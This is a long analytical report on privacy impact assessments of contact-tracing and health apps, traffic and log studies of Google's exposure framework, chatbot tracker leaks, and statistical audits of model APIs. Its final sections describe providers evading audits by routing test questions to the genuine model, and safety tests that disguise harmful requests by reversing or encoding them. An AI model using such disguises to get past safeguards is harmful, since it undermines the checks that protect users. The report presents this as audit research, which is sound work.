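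The method of rating may help to explain why the risk from Apple and Google was so hard to deal with. For each scenario, the team estimated the possible damage to several protection goals, such as confidentiality, on a four-step scale from low to very high. It took the highest of these values and multiplied it by the estimated likelihood:

risk = highest damage value × likelihood

Taking the highest value is sensible, because an average could hide severe damage to one goal behind slight damage to the others. Multiplying damage by likelihood is more of a problem. Suppose each is scored from 1 to 4. If Google misused the contact records of millions of people, the damage would be 4, and if the team thought this very unlikely, the likelihood would be 1. The result is 4, the same as for a trivial fault that happens all the time. The team could base the likelihood on access rules and logs for the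 institute's own servers, but for the framework it had to rely mostly on the companies' descriptions.

Rehak and colleagues also listed smaller questions that were still open in 2022: how the codes for the hotline and health offices were created, what happened on the portal server, and whether anyone could trace an access token back to a QR code. The safeguard the analysts had wanted most was a law limiting what anyone could do with the app, but there was no special legislation for the app, according to a research paper for members of the Bundestag, the German parliament.

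### Three other health services

Assessors of other health services in Germany and Austria faced the same choice of boundary, and each stated near the beginning what they were assessing.

The Austrian Red Cross started before Germany did. *Bericht über die Datenschutz-Folgenabschätzung für die Anwendung Stopp Corona-App* (Tschohl, Scheichenbauer and colleagues, 2020) assesses its contact-tracing app as an "application". The team began on 19 March 2020, finished the first round on 24 March, and updated the assessment as new versions of the app came out. The 106-page report of August 2020 covers the app, the Red Cross's server, a symptom questionnaire and the phone numbers of people who reported an infection, which the Red Cross kept for 30 days to prevent abuse. It also analyses the program code.

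The app at first used p2pkit, a component from a Swiss company, to exchange contacts between Android phones. In June 2020 the Red Cross switched to Apple and Google's framework. Tschohl and colleagues wrote that the switch had reduced the risks to the general risk of using a smartphone. They considered the Red Cross responsible for the framework only to the extent that the app used it, and everything else a matter between the user and Apple or Google under the companies' licence terms.

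Part of the reduction in risk was real, because the framework changed a phone's hardware address and its Bluetooth identifier at the same time, so nobody could use one to track the other. But the Red Cross had also moved the exchange of contacts from a component it had chosen to the operating system, for which it accepted less responsibility. An assessment can therefore show a lower risk partly because a function has moved outside its boundary.

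The report and outside criticism both led to changes in the app. The digital-rights groups epicenter.works and noyb and the research centre SBA Research examined an early version and published their findings. They found that a separate consent for the symptom questionnaire did not make anything clearer to users, and the Red Cross merged it with the general consent in May 2020.

The Robert Koch-Institut drew a wider boundary for its next large project, CovPass, an app for storing digital certificates of vaccination, recovery or a negative test. The *Bericht zur Datenschutz-Folgenabschätzung Digitale COVID-Zertifikate (CovPass)* (2021) covers the whole procedure around the certificates, including how doctors and pharmacies request them and how third parties check them. The institute explained that it also described processing outside its own responsibility because its risk analysis included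 risk factors from that processing. This is close to what the FIfF analysts had asked for a year earlier.

The wider boundary brought in details about how certificates were issued, which a description of the app would have missed. For instance, the head of a vaccination centre had to prove their identity in a video call with an outside company before getting an account, and then created accounts for the staff. Staff needed a physical security key and a digital certificate on their computer to log in. When they filled in the web form, the browser calculated a hash of the vaccination data and sent only the hash to the institute's service for signing. A forged certificate could do harm however well the app worked, so these controls mattered more than most of the app's features.

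The assessment still did not cover every connected system. Doctors' practices and vaccination centres reached the service through the telematics infrastructure, Germany's closed network for health data. The institute did not run this network and said it assumed the responsible parties operated it securely and lawfully. It made the same assumption about the pharmacists' portal, through which pharmacies requested certificates. It also left out the Corona-Warn-App, which could store the certificates too, and referred readers to the separate assessment of that app.

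Leaving out the Corona-Warn-App was better justified than leaving out the portal. Readers could look up the same institute's assessment of the app, but for the portal the institute offered only an assumption.

The assessment of Germany's e-prescription app has the narrowest of the three boundaries. gematik, the company responsible for the telematics infrastructure, states that the assessment covers only the app, not the e-prescription application as a whole or all of its components and services. Patients can redeem an electronic prescription without the app, for example with a printout. Their data is still processed, but the assessment of the app has very little relevance to them.

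Even so, gematik considered some risks outside the app. It begins its annex on risks with installation and notes that Apple, Google and Huawei process login and access data in their app stores on their own responsibility. It also mentions that Android users can get the app from GitHub, which lets some users avoid the stores, although few patients are likely to install an app manually.

In the CovPass assessment, the institute assumed that the telematics infrastructure was secure. In the e-prescription assessment, gematik covered only one component of that infrastructure. A patient who read both documents would find no assessment of the remaining components, though good ones may exist elsewhere.

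### Developers who helped to assess their own systems

The people who built a component usually know the most about it. Accenture, which developed the Austrian app, was part of the assessment team. For CovPass, the institute commissioned IBM, one of the two companies developing the system, to analyse the technical risks. Deutsche Telekom ran the Corona-Warn-App's servers and helped the institute with risk ratings.

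This has practical advantages. The CovPass team reported that interim results of the assessment went straight into decisions about the architecture, which would have been harder with an outside assessor who saw the system only at the end. But the institute wrote that it had avoided conflicts of interest by giving the work to external bodies and keeping its own data-protection officer out of the day-to-day assessment. Although IBM was external to the institute, it was hardly independent of the system and had an obvious interest in a favourable result.

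In Austria, the same person both wrote the assessment and advised on it. Christof Tschohl, the first author of the report, was also the Red Cross's acting data-protection officer until 9 April 2020, and the GDPR requires the controller to seek that officer's advice on the assessment. The Red Cross also consulted its regular officer. Nothing in the report suggests that Tschohl was lenient, and the time pressure in March 2020 was extreme.

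The overlap matters for the boundary because a developer can describe its own component in great detail but has less reason to ask whether the system should depend on it. Independent reviewers, like the three Austrian groups, are better placed to ask that question and can also disagree in public.

### The case for a narrow assessment

Most of these teams had practical reasons for limiting what they examined, and the reasons are better than their critics sometimes allowed.

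Somebody has to be able to finish the assessment. The first round in Austria took under a week. For the Corona-Warn-App, with its wider set of activities, Wagner and Harzendorf report that the Telekom subsidiary advising on data protection worked 10,764 hours over 37 months, or about 290 hours a month. That is nearly two people working full-time for three years, though the figure also includes time spent on incidents and users' requests. A national project can staff this much work, but the benefits office with its housing-benefit chatbot cannot.

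The analysts objected when the institute called its report a "living document". They argued that an impact assessment should reach a definite result, which the organisation then hands over to its permanent data-protection management. This is difficult to combine with a wide boundary, because the more outside parts an assessment covers, the more often one of them changes and the sooner the result is out of date.

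A narrow assessment is also easier to check. Anyone with the skills could compare the description of the Corona-Warn-App with its published source code, but they could not do the same for a laboratory's booking system or Apple's part of the framework. If gematik finds a fault in its own app, it can repair the fault, but it can only ask Huawei to change how an app store handles login data.

These are good reasons for dividing the work, but they do not show that whatever falls outside every assessment is safe. A set of narrow assessments protects people about as well as one wide assessment if every part is assessed and somebody examines the connections between the parts. In the CovPass system, for example, a user of the Corona-Warn-App could request a certificate for a negative test. The result passed from the laboratory to the test-result server and then to the certificate service, which was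 covered by a different assessment. Because the institute was the controller for both systems, it could at least have compared the two assessments. When the systems belong to different organisations, nobody may have the duty or the documents to make that comparison.

A narrow assessment is therefore reasonable if it lists the parts it leaves out, along with who has assessed each one and where. gematik's summary clearly lists what it leaves out. The CovPass report does both by referring to the Corona-Warn-App's own assessment.

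### A shared assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Organisations that buy the same AI service can also divide the work by paying for one assessment together. SURF, the cooperative through which Dutch universities and research institutes buy much of their IT, did this for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot drafts and summarises texts using the emails and documents an employee can access. Its language models come from OpenAI and run on Microsoft's servers.

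SURF commissioned the consultancy Privacy Company to assess Copilot, and the assessment was published in December 2024. It found four high risks, most of which concerned the data Microsoft collects about the use of Copilot rather than the texts employees write. Microsoft had not explained well enough what these data were or how long it kept them, and it gave incomplete answers to people who asked to see theirs. The remaining high risk was that Copilot could generate false statements about people and that employees might rely on them. SURF advised its members not to use Copilot for the time being.

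Privacy Company rated the missing information as a risk in itself, and SURF based its advice on that rating, which gave Microsoft a commercial reason to supply the information. The Robert Koch-Institut, by contrast, had accepted Apple's and Google's descriptions without verifying them.

Microsoft made changes and provided further explanations, and in September 2025 SURF published an update. No high risks remained, and two were now medium: inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers and the long retention of usage data. SURF stopped advising against Copilot and recommended caution instead. A single university would probably have achieved less, because losing one customer would have mattered little to Microsoft. SURF could also wait for better answers, which the institute could hardly do during the pandemic in 2020.

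Even with the shared assessment, each university has to assess its own use, such as which documents Copilot can reach and whether staff may use it to write about students. A similar arrangement would work for the chatbot. Several towns could commission one assessment of the model supplier, and each would then only have to examine its own leaflets, its transcripts and how its caseworkers use them.

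### Five assessments of Snap's My AI

In February 2023, Snap added My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology, to its messaging app Snapchat. It was available first to paying subscribers and, from April, to all users in the UK. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated whether Snap had assessed the risks properly.

Snap had produced four versions of its impact assessment by the time the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice in October 2023. The ICO provisionally found them inadequate, particularly on the risks to the many children aged 13 to 17 who use Snapchat. Snap completed a fifth version in November. In May 2024 the ICO closed the investigation, satisfied that this version complied with Article 35 and that Snap had taken appropriate measures against the risks.

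Snap had not built the model, but the ICO still expected it to assess what generative AI could mean for the people using its chatbot. Teenagers may confide in a chatbot that appears among their friends' messages. This risk comes from Snap's decision to put the chatbot there at least as much as from anything OpenAI did, so OpenAI could not have assessed it for Snap.

The case also lends some support to the analysts' objection to living documents. My AI had been running for about nine months when Snap finished the version that the regulator accepted, although UK law, like EU law, requires the assessment to come first. Regular revision is useful, but it also makes it easier for a company to start with a thin assessment and improve it once someone complains.

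### A pharmacy that did not exist

All these documents record what an organisation considered, which can differ from what its system does. The Robert Koch-Institut wrote that it planned to delete IP addresses immediately, but this does not show whether the servers did so. The project's low incident figures are a good record, but they do not prove that the system worked as planned, because they include only incidents that somebody noticed. Wagner and Harzendorf report fewer than ten notifications of possible data-protection incidents to Telekom's privacy department or the institute over the whole project, and at most one to the data-protection authority of Hesse, which issued no reprimand.

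Bock suggested that a trusted third party test the parts that have to stay secret and publish the criteria it used. The controller could then include the result in its assessment. A reader would learn much more from an entry such as "tested by an independent laboratory against these criteria" than from "assumed to be secure".

The pharmacists' portal shows that a test can find a weakness where an assessment only assumes security. In July 2021, two security researchers used forged papers to register an invented pharmacy with the portal and obtained vaccination certificates through it, the newspaper Handelsblatt reported. The pharmacists' association stopped issuing certificates for a time. Over the following weeks, the Robert Koch-Institut approved three more versions of the CovPass assessment. The last, dated 7 September 2021, still contains the assumption that the portal's components and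 services were secure.

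## What intercepted traffic and phone logs revealed

The Robert Koch-Institut had to rely on what Apple and Google told it about the exposure-notification framework. Outside researchers could not inspect the framework either, but they could monitor what a phone running it sent over the internet and read the phone's log of its software's activity. Both methods revealed facts about parts of the system that nobody had publicly assessed.

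### Reading a phone's encrypted traffic

In *Contact Tracing App Privacy*, Leith and Farrell (2020) of Trinity College Dublin recorded what the contact-tracing apps of Germany, Italy, Switzerland, Austria, Denmark, Spain, Poland, Latvia and Ireland sent from an Android phone. INFOCOM, a computer networking conference, later accepted the study, according to a project page at the university.

Apps encrypt their connections, so someone listening in on the Wi-Fi can see which server a phone contacts but not what it sends. Leith and Farrell therefore used a laptop as the phone's Wi-Fi access point. When an app opened a connection, the laptop impersonated the destination server by presenting a forged certificate, the digital document a server uses to prove its identity. The laptop then decrypted and logged the traffic and passed it on to the real server through a second connection.

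Modern apps reject forged certificates, so the researchers used a phone whose operating system they fully controlled and altered the apps while they were running. They replaced the function that checks certificates with one that always approves them. This was fairly easy for most of the health apps. It took much more work for Google Play Services, the Google software package that contains the framework on Android, because its code is closed and deliberately scrambled, and it checks certificates in its own way.

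To measure the least data a user could share with Google, the researchers disabled Chrome, Gmail, Maps, YouTube and the app store, and switched off every Google setting they could find except exposure notification. They then recorded the traffic while each app started up and while it sat idle on its main screen. They looked for any value that stayed the same from one message to the next, because such a value lets the recipient recognise the phone.

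The researchers did not press the button for reporting an infection, since that could have disrupted a live health service. Their study therefore does not cover the upload of daily keys, the most sensitive transmission in the system.

### Nine health apps and Google Play Services

Leith and Farrell called the German, Swiss, Austrian and Italian apps exemplary. The German app fetched its settings and the published keys from a national server, no more than about four times a day, and sent nothing that could link one request to another. This is good evidence for the institute's claims about the app, because it comes from outsiders who examined the traffic instead of relying on the documents.

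Some of the other apps did worse. The Latvian app sent Google's analytics service data on how people moved through its screens, which could reveal that someone was thinking of taking a test, since they would probably linger on the screens about testing. The Irish app attached a token to almost every request, so requests from the same phone could be linked, and it sent the phone's serial number to Google as part of a security check. The Danish app did not check thoroughly that it was connected to the right server, so an employer that inspected the traffic of work phones could have noticed an employee uploading keys.

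Google Play Services sent far more data than any of the health apps. With the phone's "Usage & diagnostics" setting on, it contacted Google every 17.5 minutes on average. Every connection reveals the phone's IP address, which gives a rough location. Several times an hour, the data included the phone number and the SIM card's serial number. A few times a day, Play Services also sent the phone's IMEI, which identifies the handset to mobile networks, along with its hardware serial number, its Wi-Fi address and the user's email address. "It's hard to imagine a more intrusive data collection setup", Leith said in Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers question Google Play component of COVID tracker apps* (2020).

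Most of this was general data collection unrelated to the pandemic. A smaller part was telemetry on how the exposure notification framework was set up and working. Users could stop the telemetry by turning off the "Usage & diagnostics" setting, but it was on by default, and even the researchers overlooked it at first.

| | Setting on | Setting off |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between connections to Google | 17.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
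| Telemetry about exposure notification | Sent | Not sent |
| Phone number and SIM serial number | Sent | Sent |

Google confirmed to the researchers that the only way to stop the general collection was to disable Play Services, which would also have disabled the contact-tracing app.

Google can use frequent connections to follow a phone from one IP address to the next, and it states in its privacy policy that it estimates location from IP addresses. But the researchers could not tell whether Google did so with these requests. They tested only Android, so their results do not cover iPhones.

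### "With or without the Covid Tracker app"

Google told the researchers that its telemetry was "an industry practice". It told The Journal, an Irish news site, that Apple and Google did not receive information about the user, the user's location or nearby devices, in keeping with their commitments for exposure notification. Ireland's health service, the HSE, warned against confusing how Google treats all its users with how the Irish app works. *Concerns over Google Play Services reignited over Covid apps*, The Journal's article, reported both replies and noted that the issue had been known for years. Even a critic, Elizabeth Farries of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said Google was collecting these data "with or without the Covid Tracker app".

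Leith and Farrell did not dispute this, having written themselves that the collection begins as soon as Play Services is enabled. The disagreement was over whether the data collection mattered to an assessment of the app.

The objection is partly right. Ben already had an ordinary Android phone, so installing the Corona-Warn-App gave Google little new information about him, and deleting it would not have stopped Google from receiving his phone number. It would be wrong to count that collection as a harm caused by the app. Advice to avoid the app for this reason would have deprived him of warnings and gained him almost no privacy.

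But the objection holds only if Play Services was already running. Android works without it, and Leith and Farrell mention that this is common in China. Somebody who had disabled Play Services to keep data from Google would have had to switch it back on to use the official app, so the app would have caused all of the collection from that person's phone. Probably few people in Germany had done this, but they were the ones who minded the collection most. The government had also given everyone else a reason to keep Play Services on. Leith and Farrell thought that health authorities were in effect pressing whole populations to take part in corporate surveillance. That is strong wording for voluntary apps, but an authority that asks everybody to install an app should at least know what the app depends on.

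The telemetry about exposure notification was also new, because only phones that used the framework had any to send. The "industry practice" defence is weak here because the public had been told that this system was built with unusual care for privacy.

Google's reply and the researchers' measurements can both be true, because Google was describing only the data it received through exposure notification, while the researchers measured everything sent by Google Play Services, the package that contains it. Google told users on its website that their identity was not shared with the company. Few readers would have understood that this applied only to exposure notification, and that another function of Play Services was sending Google their email address.

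The objection also does not settle whether the general collection was lawful. Leith and Farrell thought the lack of an opt-out conflicted with the GDPR and recommended that data-protection authorities look into it. The Robert Koch-Institut could not have resolved that question, which was mainly between Google and the regulators, but it could have told users that the app required a package that regularly sent their phone number to Google.

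An assessor should therefore use the baseline to work out how much harm the app adds, but not to decide which parts to examine. An existing channel for collecting data can become more dangerous when a new service creates new data that the channel can collect.

### Testing the closed framework from outside

The same researchers, Leith and Farrell, also tested from the outside how the framework measured encounters, in *Google/Apple Exposure Notification Due Diligence*, a paper for a security workshop in February 2021. The HSE had arranged with Google for them to use the interface, which was normally reserved for health authorities. They wrote an app that broadcast identifiers in the framework's format, placed two phones at known distances and repeatedly queried the framework to see what it reported.

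The framework estimates distance from attenuation, the loss of signal strength between two phones. From the answers, the researchers worked out the calculation:

attenuation = stated transmission power − (received signal strength + correction for the phone model)

For two Google Pixel 2 phones one metre apart, the stated power was −16 decibels, the received strength about −82 and the correction −4, which gives an attenuation of 70. A phone broadcasts on three radio channels, and reception differs between them. The framework used only one, so two phones could appear further apart than they were.

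The framework also measured time coarsely. Phones scanned every three and a half to five minutes, longer than the three-minute interval that the Corona-Warn-App's developers had assumed. It could report 20 minutes for an encounter that had lasted 15. When two phones spent five minutes together, five apart and another five together, the framework reported a single encounter of about 20 minutes, twice the time they had actually spent together. The "exposure duration" also included time when the phones were four metres apart.

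The framework could still be useful. The researchers objected mainly that nobody had discussed these choices in public. Google could also change them without notice. After the tests, it changed the stated transmission power for the Pixel 2 from −16 to −31 decibels to compensate for differences between phone models. If everything else stayed the same, the calculated attenuation between two phones a metre apart would have fallen from 70 to 55 decibels. A health authority that counted only encounters below 63 decibels would have ignored this encounter before the update and counted it afterwards, without changing anything itself.

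### Published code and the microG replacement

Apple and Google had published the specifications for the framework's cryptography and Bluetooth messages, so outsiders could build their own transmitter. After talking to the researchers, Google also added details about the single channel and the calculation of attenuation to its documentation. Leith and Farrell were right that the framework itself was not open source when they finished the first version of their study in June 2020. Google later published parts of the Android code. Readers can check the logic in these extracts, but they can't tell from them whether a particular phone runs the same code.

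The free-software project microG wrote a replacement for Play Services whose code anyone could read, and the alternative Android version of the Corona-Warn-App used it. Leith and Farrell had written in July 2020 that there was no way around Play Services, but this was no longer true once the microG version was available.

The replacement also weakens the baseline objection. It shows that warning people about infections on Android did not technically require a package that sends Google a phone number and an email address, and that this collection came with Google's version of the framework.

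Switching to microG protected people only on their own phones. Their identifiers still reached the phones of everyone they met, and most of the Android ones ran Google's version.

### Contact identifiers in the system log

In February 2021 the privacy-analysis firm AppCensus, which was testing the framework for the US Department of Homeland Security, found a fault in Google's version. Android keeps a system log, a running record that helps developers trace crashes. AppCensus' *Why Google Should Stop Logging Contact-Tracing Data* explains that the framework wrote every identifier the phone sent or received to this log. The framework recorded each received identifier alongside the Bluetooth address of the phone that sent it.

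Ordinary apps have not been able to read the system log since 2012, but phone makers, network operators and their commercial partners can install privileged apps before a phone is sold, and many of these have permission to read the log. AppCensus found that 54 of the 77 pre-installed apps on a Xiaomi Redmi Note 9 had this permission, as did 89 of the 131 on a Samsung Galaxy A11.

Suppose one of these apps had sent Anna's log to its maker. The maker could check the identifiers in the log against the published daily keys and learn that she was infected. It could also repeat the framework's calculation to find out whether she had been exposed. It might also be able to identify her, because the phone records its name in the log at startup, and many people name their phone after themselves.

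A company with the logs of many users could work out who had met whom, which the decentralised design was supposed to prevent. The Bluetooth addresses added a further risk, because some companies and volunteer projects keep databases of where they have observed such addresses. A company that combined these databases with the logs might reconstruct where an infected person had been. iPhone users were also exposed to this, because nearby Android phones logged their identifiers.

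AppCensus stressed that this was a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in decentralised contact tracing. According to The Markup's *Google Promised Its Contact Tracing App Was Completely Private—But It Wasn’t* (2021), AppCensus found no similar problem on iPhones and no app that had collected the data. The evidence shows that companies had access to the data, but not that any of them used it. A company that already uploaded logs for crash reports might have collected the identifiers without noticing.

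AppCensus reported the fault to Google on 19 February 2021. Google's Android privacy engineers replied that only privileged apps could read the log, and its security team decided the fault was not serious enough for a reward. AppCensus co-founder Joel Reardon said the fix required deleting one line of code. When The Markup published the story on 27 April, Google said it had begun rolling out a fix several weeks earlier. Serge Egelman, the firm's other co-founder, said Google had dismissed the problem until the journalists called.

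Two users sued Google on the day the story appeared. The later settlement dates the code changes to 21 April, 5 May and 26 May 2021, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022). The first change therefore came two months after the report and less than a week before the article, and the last came a month after the article. Google also asked its partners to delete any sensitive data they had acquired, and it promised not to reverse the changes. It said it had found no evidence of misuse. The settlement paid no damages to users. In October 2022 the judge indicated he would probably give final approval, as Courthouse News' *Judge likely to sign off on settlement with Google users* reported.

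The plaintiffs had made the more serious allegation that phones also sent the logged data to Google's own servers (Lieff Cabraser, *Plaintiffs’ Brief in Support of Preliminary Settlement Approval*, 2022). Because the parties settled, no court decided whether this was true.

Pre-installed apps had been able to read the phone's log for years before the pandemic, and their access did not depend on a contact-tracing app. The log became more dangerous when Google's framework began writing health-related data to it. An assessor who listed only the official parts of the Corona-Warn-App would have had no reason to think of Samsung's browser, one of the pre-installed apps with access. She could have found the problem by connecting a test phone to a computer and reading its log.

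### Trackers on chatbot pages

Researchers have since used similar methods on AI chatbots, where the data most at risk are the users' own words. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened accounts with 20 popular chatbots and typed "pregnancy test near me" into each. They recorded everything the browser sent and searched it for the question, for identifiers of the conversation and for the user's name and email address, including scrambled and compressed versions.

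Seventeen of the 20 chatbots shared information with at least one outside company. Fifteen passed on the web address or identifier of the conversation. Three of them, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records activity on a page for the site's owner to replay. All three named some outside recipients in their privacy policies but left out Clarity. Seven chatbots offered a private mode, in which the researchers found no content or identity going to outside companies.

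A larger study, *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026), looked at what sets off these transmissions. It tested 42 chatbot sites in May 2026, including 17 for education, health or legal advice. The researchers held two conversations on each site and switched between them. For the sites that leaked, they then repeated single steps in a modified browser that logged which script read which part of the page.

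| What reached trackers | Sites, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Title of the conversation | 21 |
| The user's exact words | 9 |
| Title or words, and also the user's email address | 19 |
| Conversation and email address, at the same company | 15 |

On eight of those 15 sites, the researchers also found the email address and the conversation in the same request, or saw an identifier that linked the two. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and the email address together to Meta and to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

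Conversations usually leaked unintentionally. Trackers routinely read a web page's title, which in an online shop might be "Men's Running Shoes". Many chatbots summarise the user's first message and use the summary as the page title, so trackers read that too. Of nine sites that the researchers examined in the modified browser, six leaked the title or the message as soon as the user sent the message. All nine did so when the user returned to an earlier conversation, so a tester who asked one question and closed the browser would have missed the leak on three sites.

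The two studies do not fully agree. Bekos and colleagues also tested Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, but none of the three is among the nine sites where they found the user's exact words. The sites may have changed between the studies. Bekos and colleagues may also have missed some text, which would make nine an underestimate. The search they describe covers plain and web-encoded text, while Jazlan and colleagues also unpacked compressed data.

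Bekos and colleagues worked from the eastern United States and accepted all cookies, so a visitor in Germany who refuses them might be better protected. Site owners can also repair such leaks quickly. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers involved during the study, and TheLawGPT changed a tracker's settings after the researchers notified it.

These results apply to the town's housing-benefit chatbot. If the chatbot turned the tenant's first message into a page title such as "Rent arrears after illness", the analytics script could send that title along with her IP address. The town could find this out in an afternoon by typing an unusual phrase into the chatbot and searching the outgoing traffic for it, provided the tester also reopened an old conversation. It would not learn this from the analytics supplier's contract or from its own description of the service.

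### Behind the first server

Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What's On Your Mind?*, used this method on mental-health apps for Android. They entered the phrase "PURPLE-CANARY-1234" in 12 apps and looked for it in the traffic. In the five apps that they could use and whose traffic they could decrypt, the phrase went to the app's own servers, and they could not trace it further.

Of the 25 apps in the study, 14 have privacy policies stating that outside AI companies process users' data, but only five name the companies. A researcher can see when an app calls a model supplier directly from the phone, but not when the app's server makes the call. The researchers could decrypt the traffic of only eight of the 20 apps they were able to use. For the other 12, they could see which servers the phone contacted but not what it sent.

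The contact-tracing framework was easier to study through intercepted traffic and phone logs than a chatbot would be, because recording and matching took place on a phone that the researchers controlled. A chatbot runs mostly on servers. The tenant's browser connects only to the town's server, so a traffic capture on her phone would not show the safety filter, the model supplier or the stored transcript.

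A capture can also make a service look more self-contained than it is. Microsoft's Copilot sends its Clarity data to an address belonging to Copilot, so a count of outside addresses would miss Clarity. Jazlan and colleagues classified Gemini as having no outside recipients because Google owns both Gemini and the analytics service on its page. That classification is correct about ownership, but it does not show users what Google does with the data.

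Captured traffic also cannot verify promises about deletion. The Robert Koch-Institut said it kept IP addresses for only a "technical second", and the operator of the chatbot service Duck.ai states that it removes users' IP addresses before it forwards their questions to AI companies. In both cases a capture can confirm that the address reached the server, but it would look the same if the operator kept the address for years.

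The town can see one step further than its tenant because it can log what its own server sends to the filter company and the model API. If the town has promised to remove the tenant's name, it can check that the name is missing from those messages. The town's logs do not show what happens after that, including whether the model supplier stores the message or passes it to another company.

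## What tests of model services can detect

The town's logs cover nothing beyond the model API. The town knows which model it pays for, but not whether the supplier runs that model, stores it at reduced numerical precision to save memory, or adds filters and instructions around it. Its only evidence is the answers it receives. If an auditor has a trusted copy of the model, she can send the same questions to the copy and to the service and compare the results.

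An auditor has to compare whole collections of answers because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The model builds its text from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and normally picks each token at random from the more likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token, but tiny rounding differences between machines can still change a close choice. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models at temperature zero, and the answers never matched exactly.

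### A test with eight answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the auditor can run the reference copy herself. For a closed model, she can use the developer's official service as the reference, or the same service at an earlier date.

She asks both sources the same questions several times and computes the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

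MMD = average similarity of two reference answers + average similarity of two service answers − 2 × average similarity of a reference answer and a service answer

Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers to the same question have the same token. If both sources run the same model in the same way, the three averages are about equal and the MMD is close to zero.

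Suppose the auditor asks each source four times when the tenant can start claiming housing benefit. The reference copy answers "from this month" every time, and the service answers "from next month" every time. If each word counts as one token, two identical answers match in three positions, and two different answers match in two. The MMD is 3 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 2.

To find out whether an MMD of 2 is large, she uses a permutation test. She pools all eight answers, divides them into two groups of four in every possible way, and computes the MMD for each division. If the source made no difference, the real division should look like any other. Of the 70 divisions, only the real one and the same one with its groups swapped reach an MMD of 2. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the source made no difference, is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03. This is below the usual threshold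 of 0.05, so she concludes that the sources differ.

Suppose the reference gives "this month" in three of its four answers and the service gives it in only one. The MMD is 0.25, and 34 of the 70 divisions produce an MMD at least that large. With a p-value of 0.49 she can't conclude anything, although the service may well be giving a different date three times as often as the reference. She would need more answers. Real tests use hundreds, and they use random shuffles because there are too many divisions to try them all.

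### Thirty-one endpoints in the summer of 2024

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They asked for continuations of 25 Wikipedia snippets, ten per snippet on average. The alterations included quantisation (storing a model in reduced precision) and adding a hidden watermark to a model's text. In the median case, the test detected the alteration 77.4% of the time, but the rate varied widely. The test always detected an 8-bit version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but it detected an 8-bit version of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time, hardly more often than it raised a false alarm.

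They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one of four Llama models offered by one of nine companies. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights: all four at Perplexity, three of four at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint tested at Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. Each audit cost a dollar or less.

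A different distribution of answers is not necessarily worse, and the test does not show why it differs. Some differences were large, though. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

The choice of prompts also mattered. Those that asked for code or detailed explanations exposed more endpoints than the Wikipedia snippets did. A test based on Wikipedia articles would probably miss a filter that reacts only to certain subjects, so the town would do better to test with questions about rent and illness.

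### Quantised, mixed and disguised substitutes

A dishonest provider might have reason to evade such a test. Cai and colleagues examined how well the available methods work against a provider who wants to save money without getting caught.

In these tests, comparing text was a weak way to detect quantisation. Programs trained to recognise a model by its style can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, but they did no better than guessing between a model and its quantised version. Scores on standard benchmarks also barely changed. If average accuracy hardly changes, the average user loses little, but the town also has to care about particular questions, which an average doesn't measure.

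It is even harder to detect a provider that mixes answers from the genuine model and a quantised one. When only one answer in five came from the quantised model, the MMD test performed no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method meant to withstand such rerouting. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor takes one answer per question from the service and about a hundred from her own copy of the genuine model, then checks whether the service's answer ranks among them as an answer from the same model should. She does not have to send the service the same question repeatedly, which might reveal that she is testing it.

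Log probabilities, the numbers by which a model ranks possible tokens, are much more informative than text. But providers decide whether to release them, and Cai and colleagues listed several that did not in March 2025, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service.

### Resellers and a test of safety behaviour

The clearest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and audited 24 endpoints at three of the most popular.

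Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which sends a model selected questions and compares its answers with a database of known models. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, so not all the failures were downgrades.

Zhang and colleagues also checked their methods on endpoints they had set up themselves, where they knew which model was running. Fingerprinting missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that had no substitution. The MMD test missed almost 19% of substitutions. *KBF* (2026), a newer method that identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge, detected all 155 economically relevant substitutions across 16 endpoints, with no false alarms in 16 controls. However, complete swaps between unrelated models are the easy case, and Gao and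 colleagues had also detected all of those in their simulations.

The most useful result for a deployer is that an endpoint can pass the fingerprint test and still perform much worse than the developer's own service. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical licensing exam questions fell from about 84% on Google's service to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers cut the model's reasoning time to save money, but they could not confirm it.

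They also measured safety by sending harmful requests in disguise and having another model score the replies from 0 (harmless) to 1. When they reversed the characters of each request, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on the official service and about 0.67 through the resellers. When they encoded the requests, GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 on the official service and 0.04 through one reseller, which is double but still very low. The lower Gemini scores could mislead someone testing through a reseller into thinking the official model is safer than it is.

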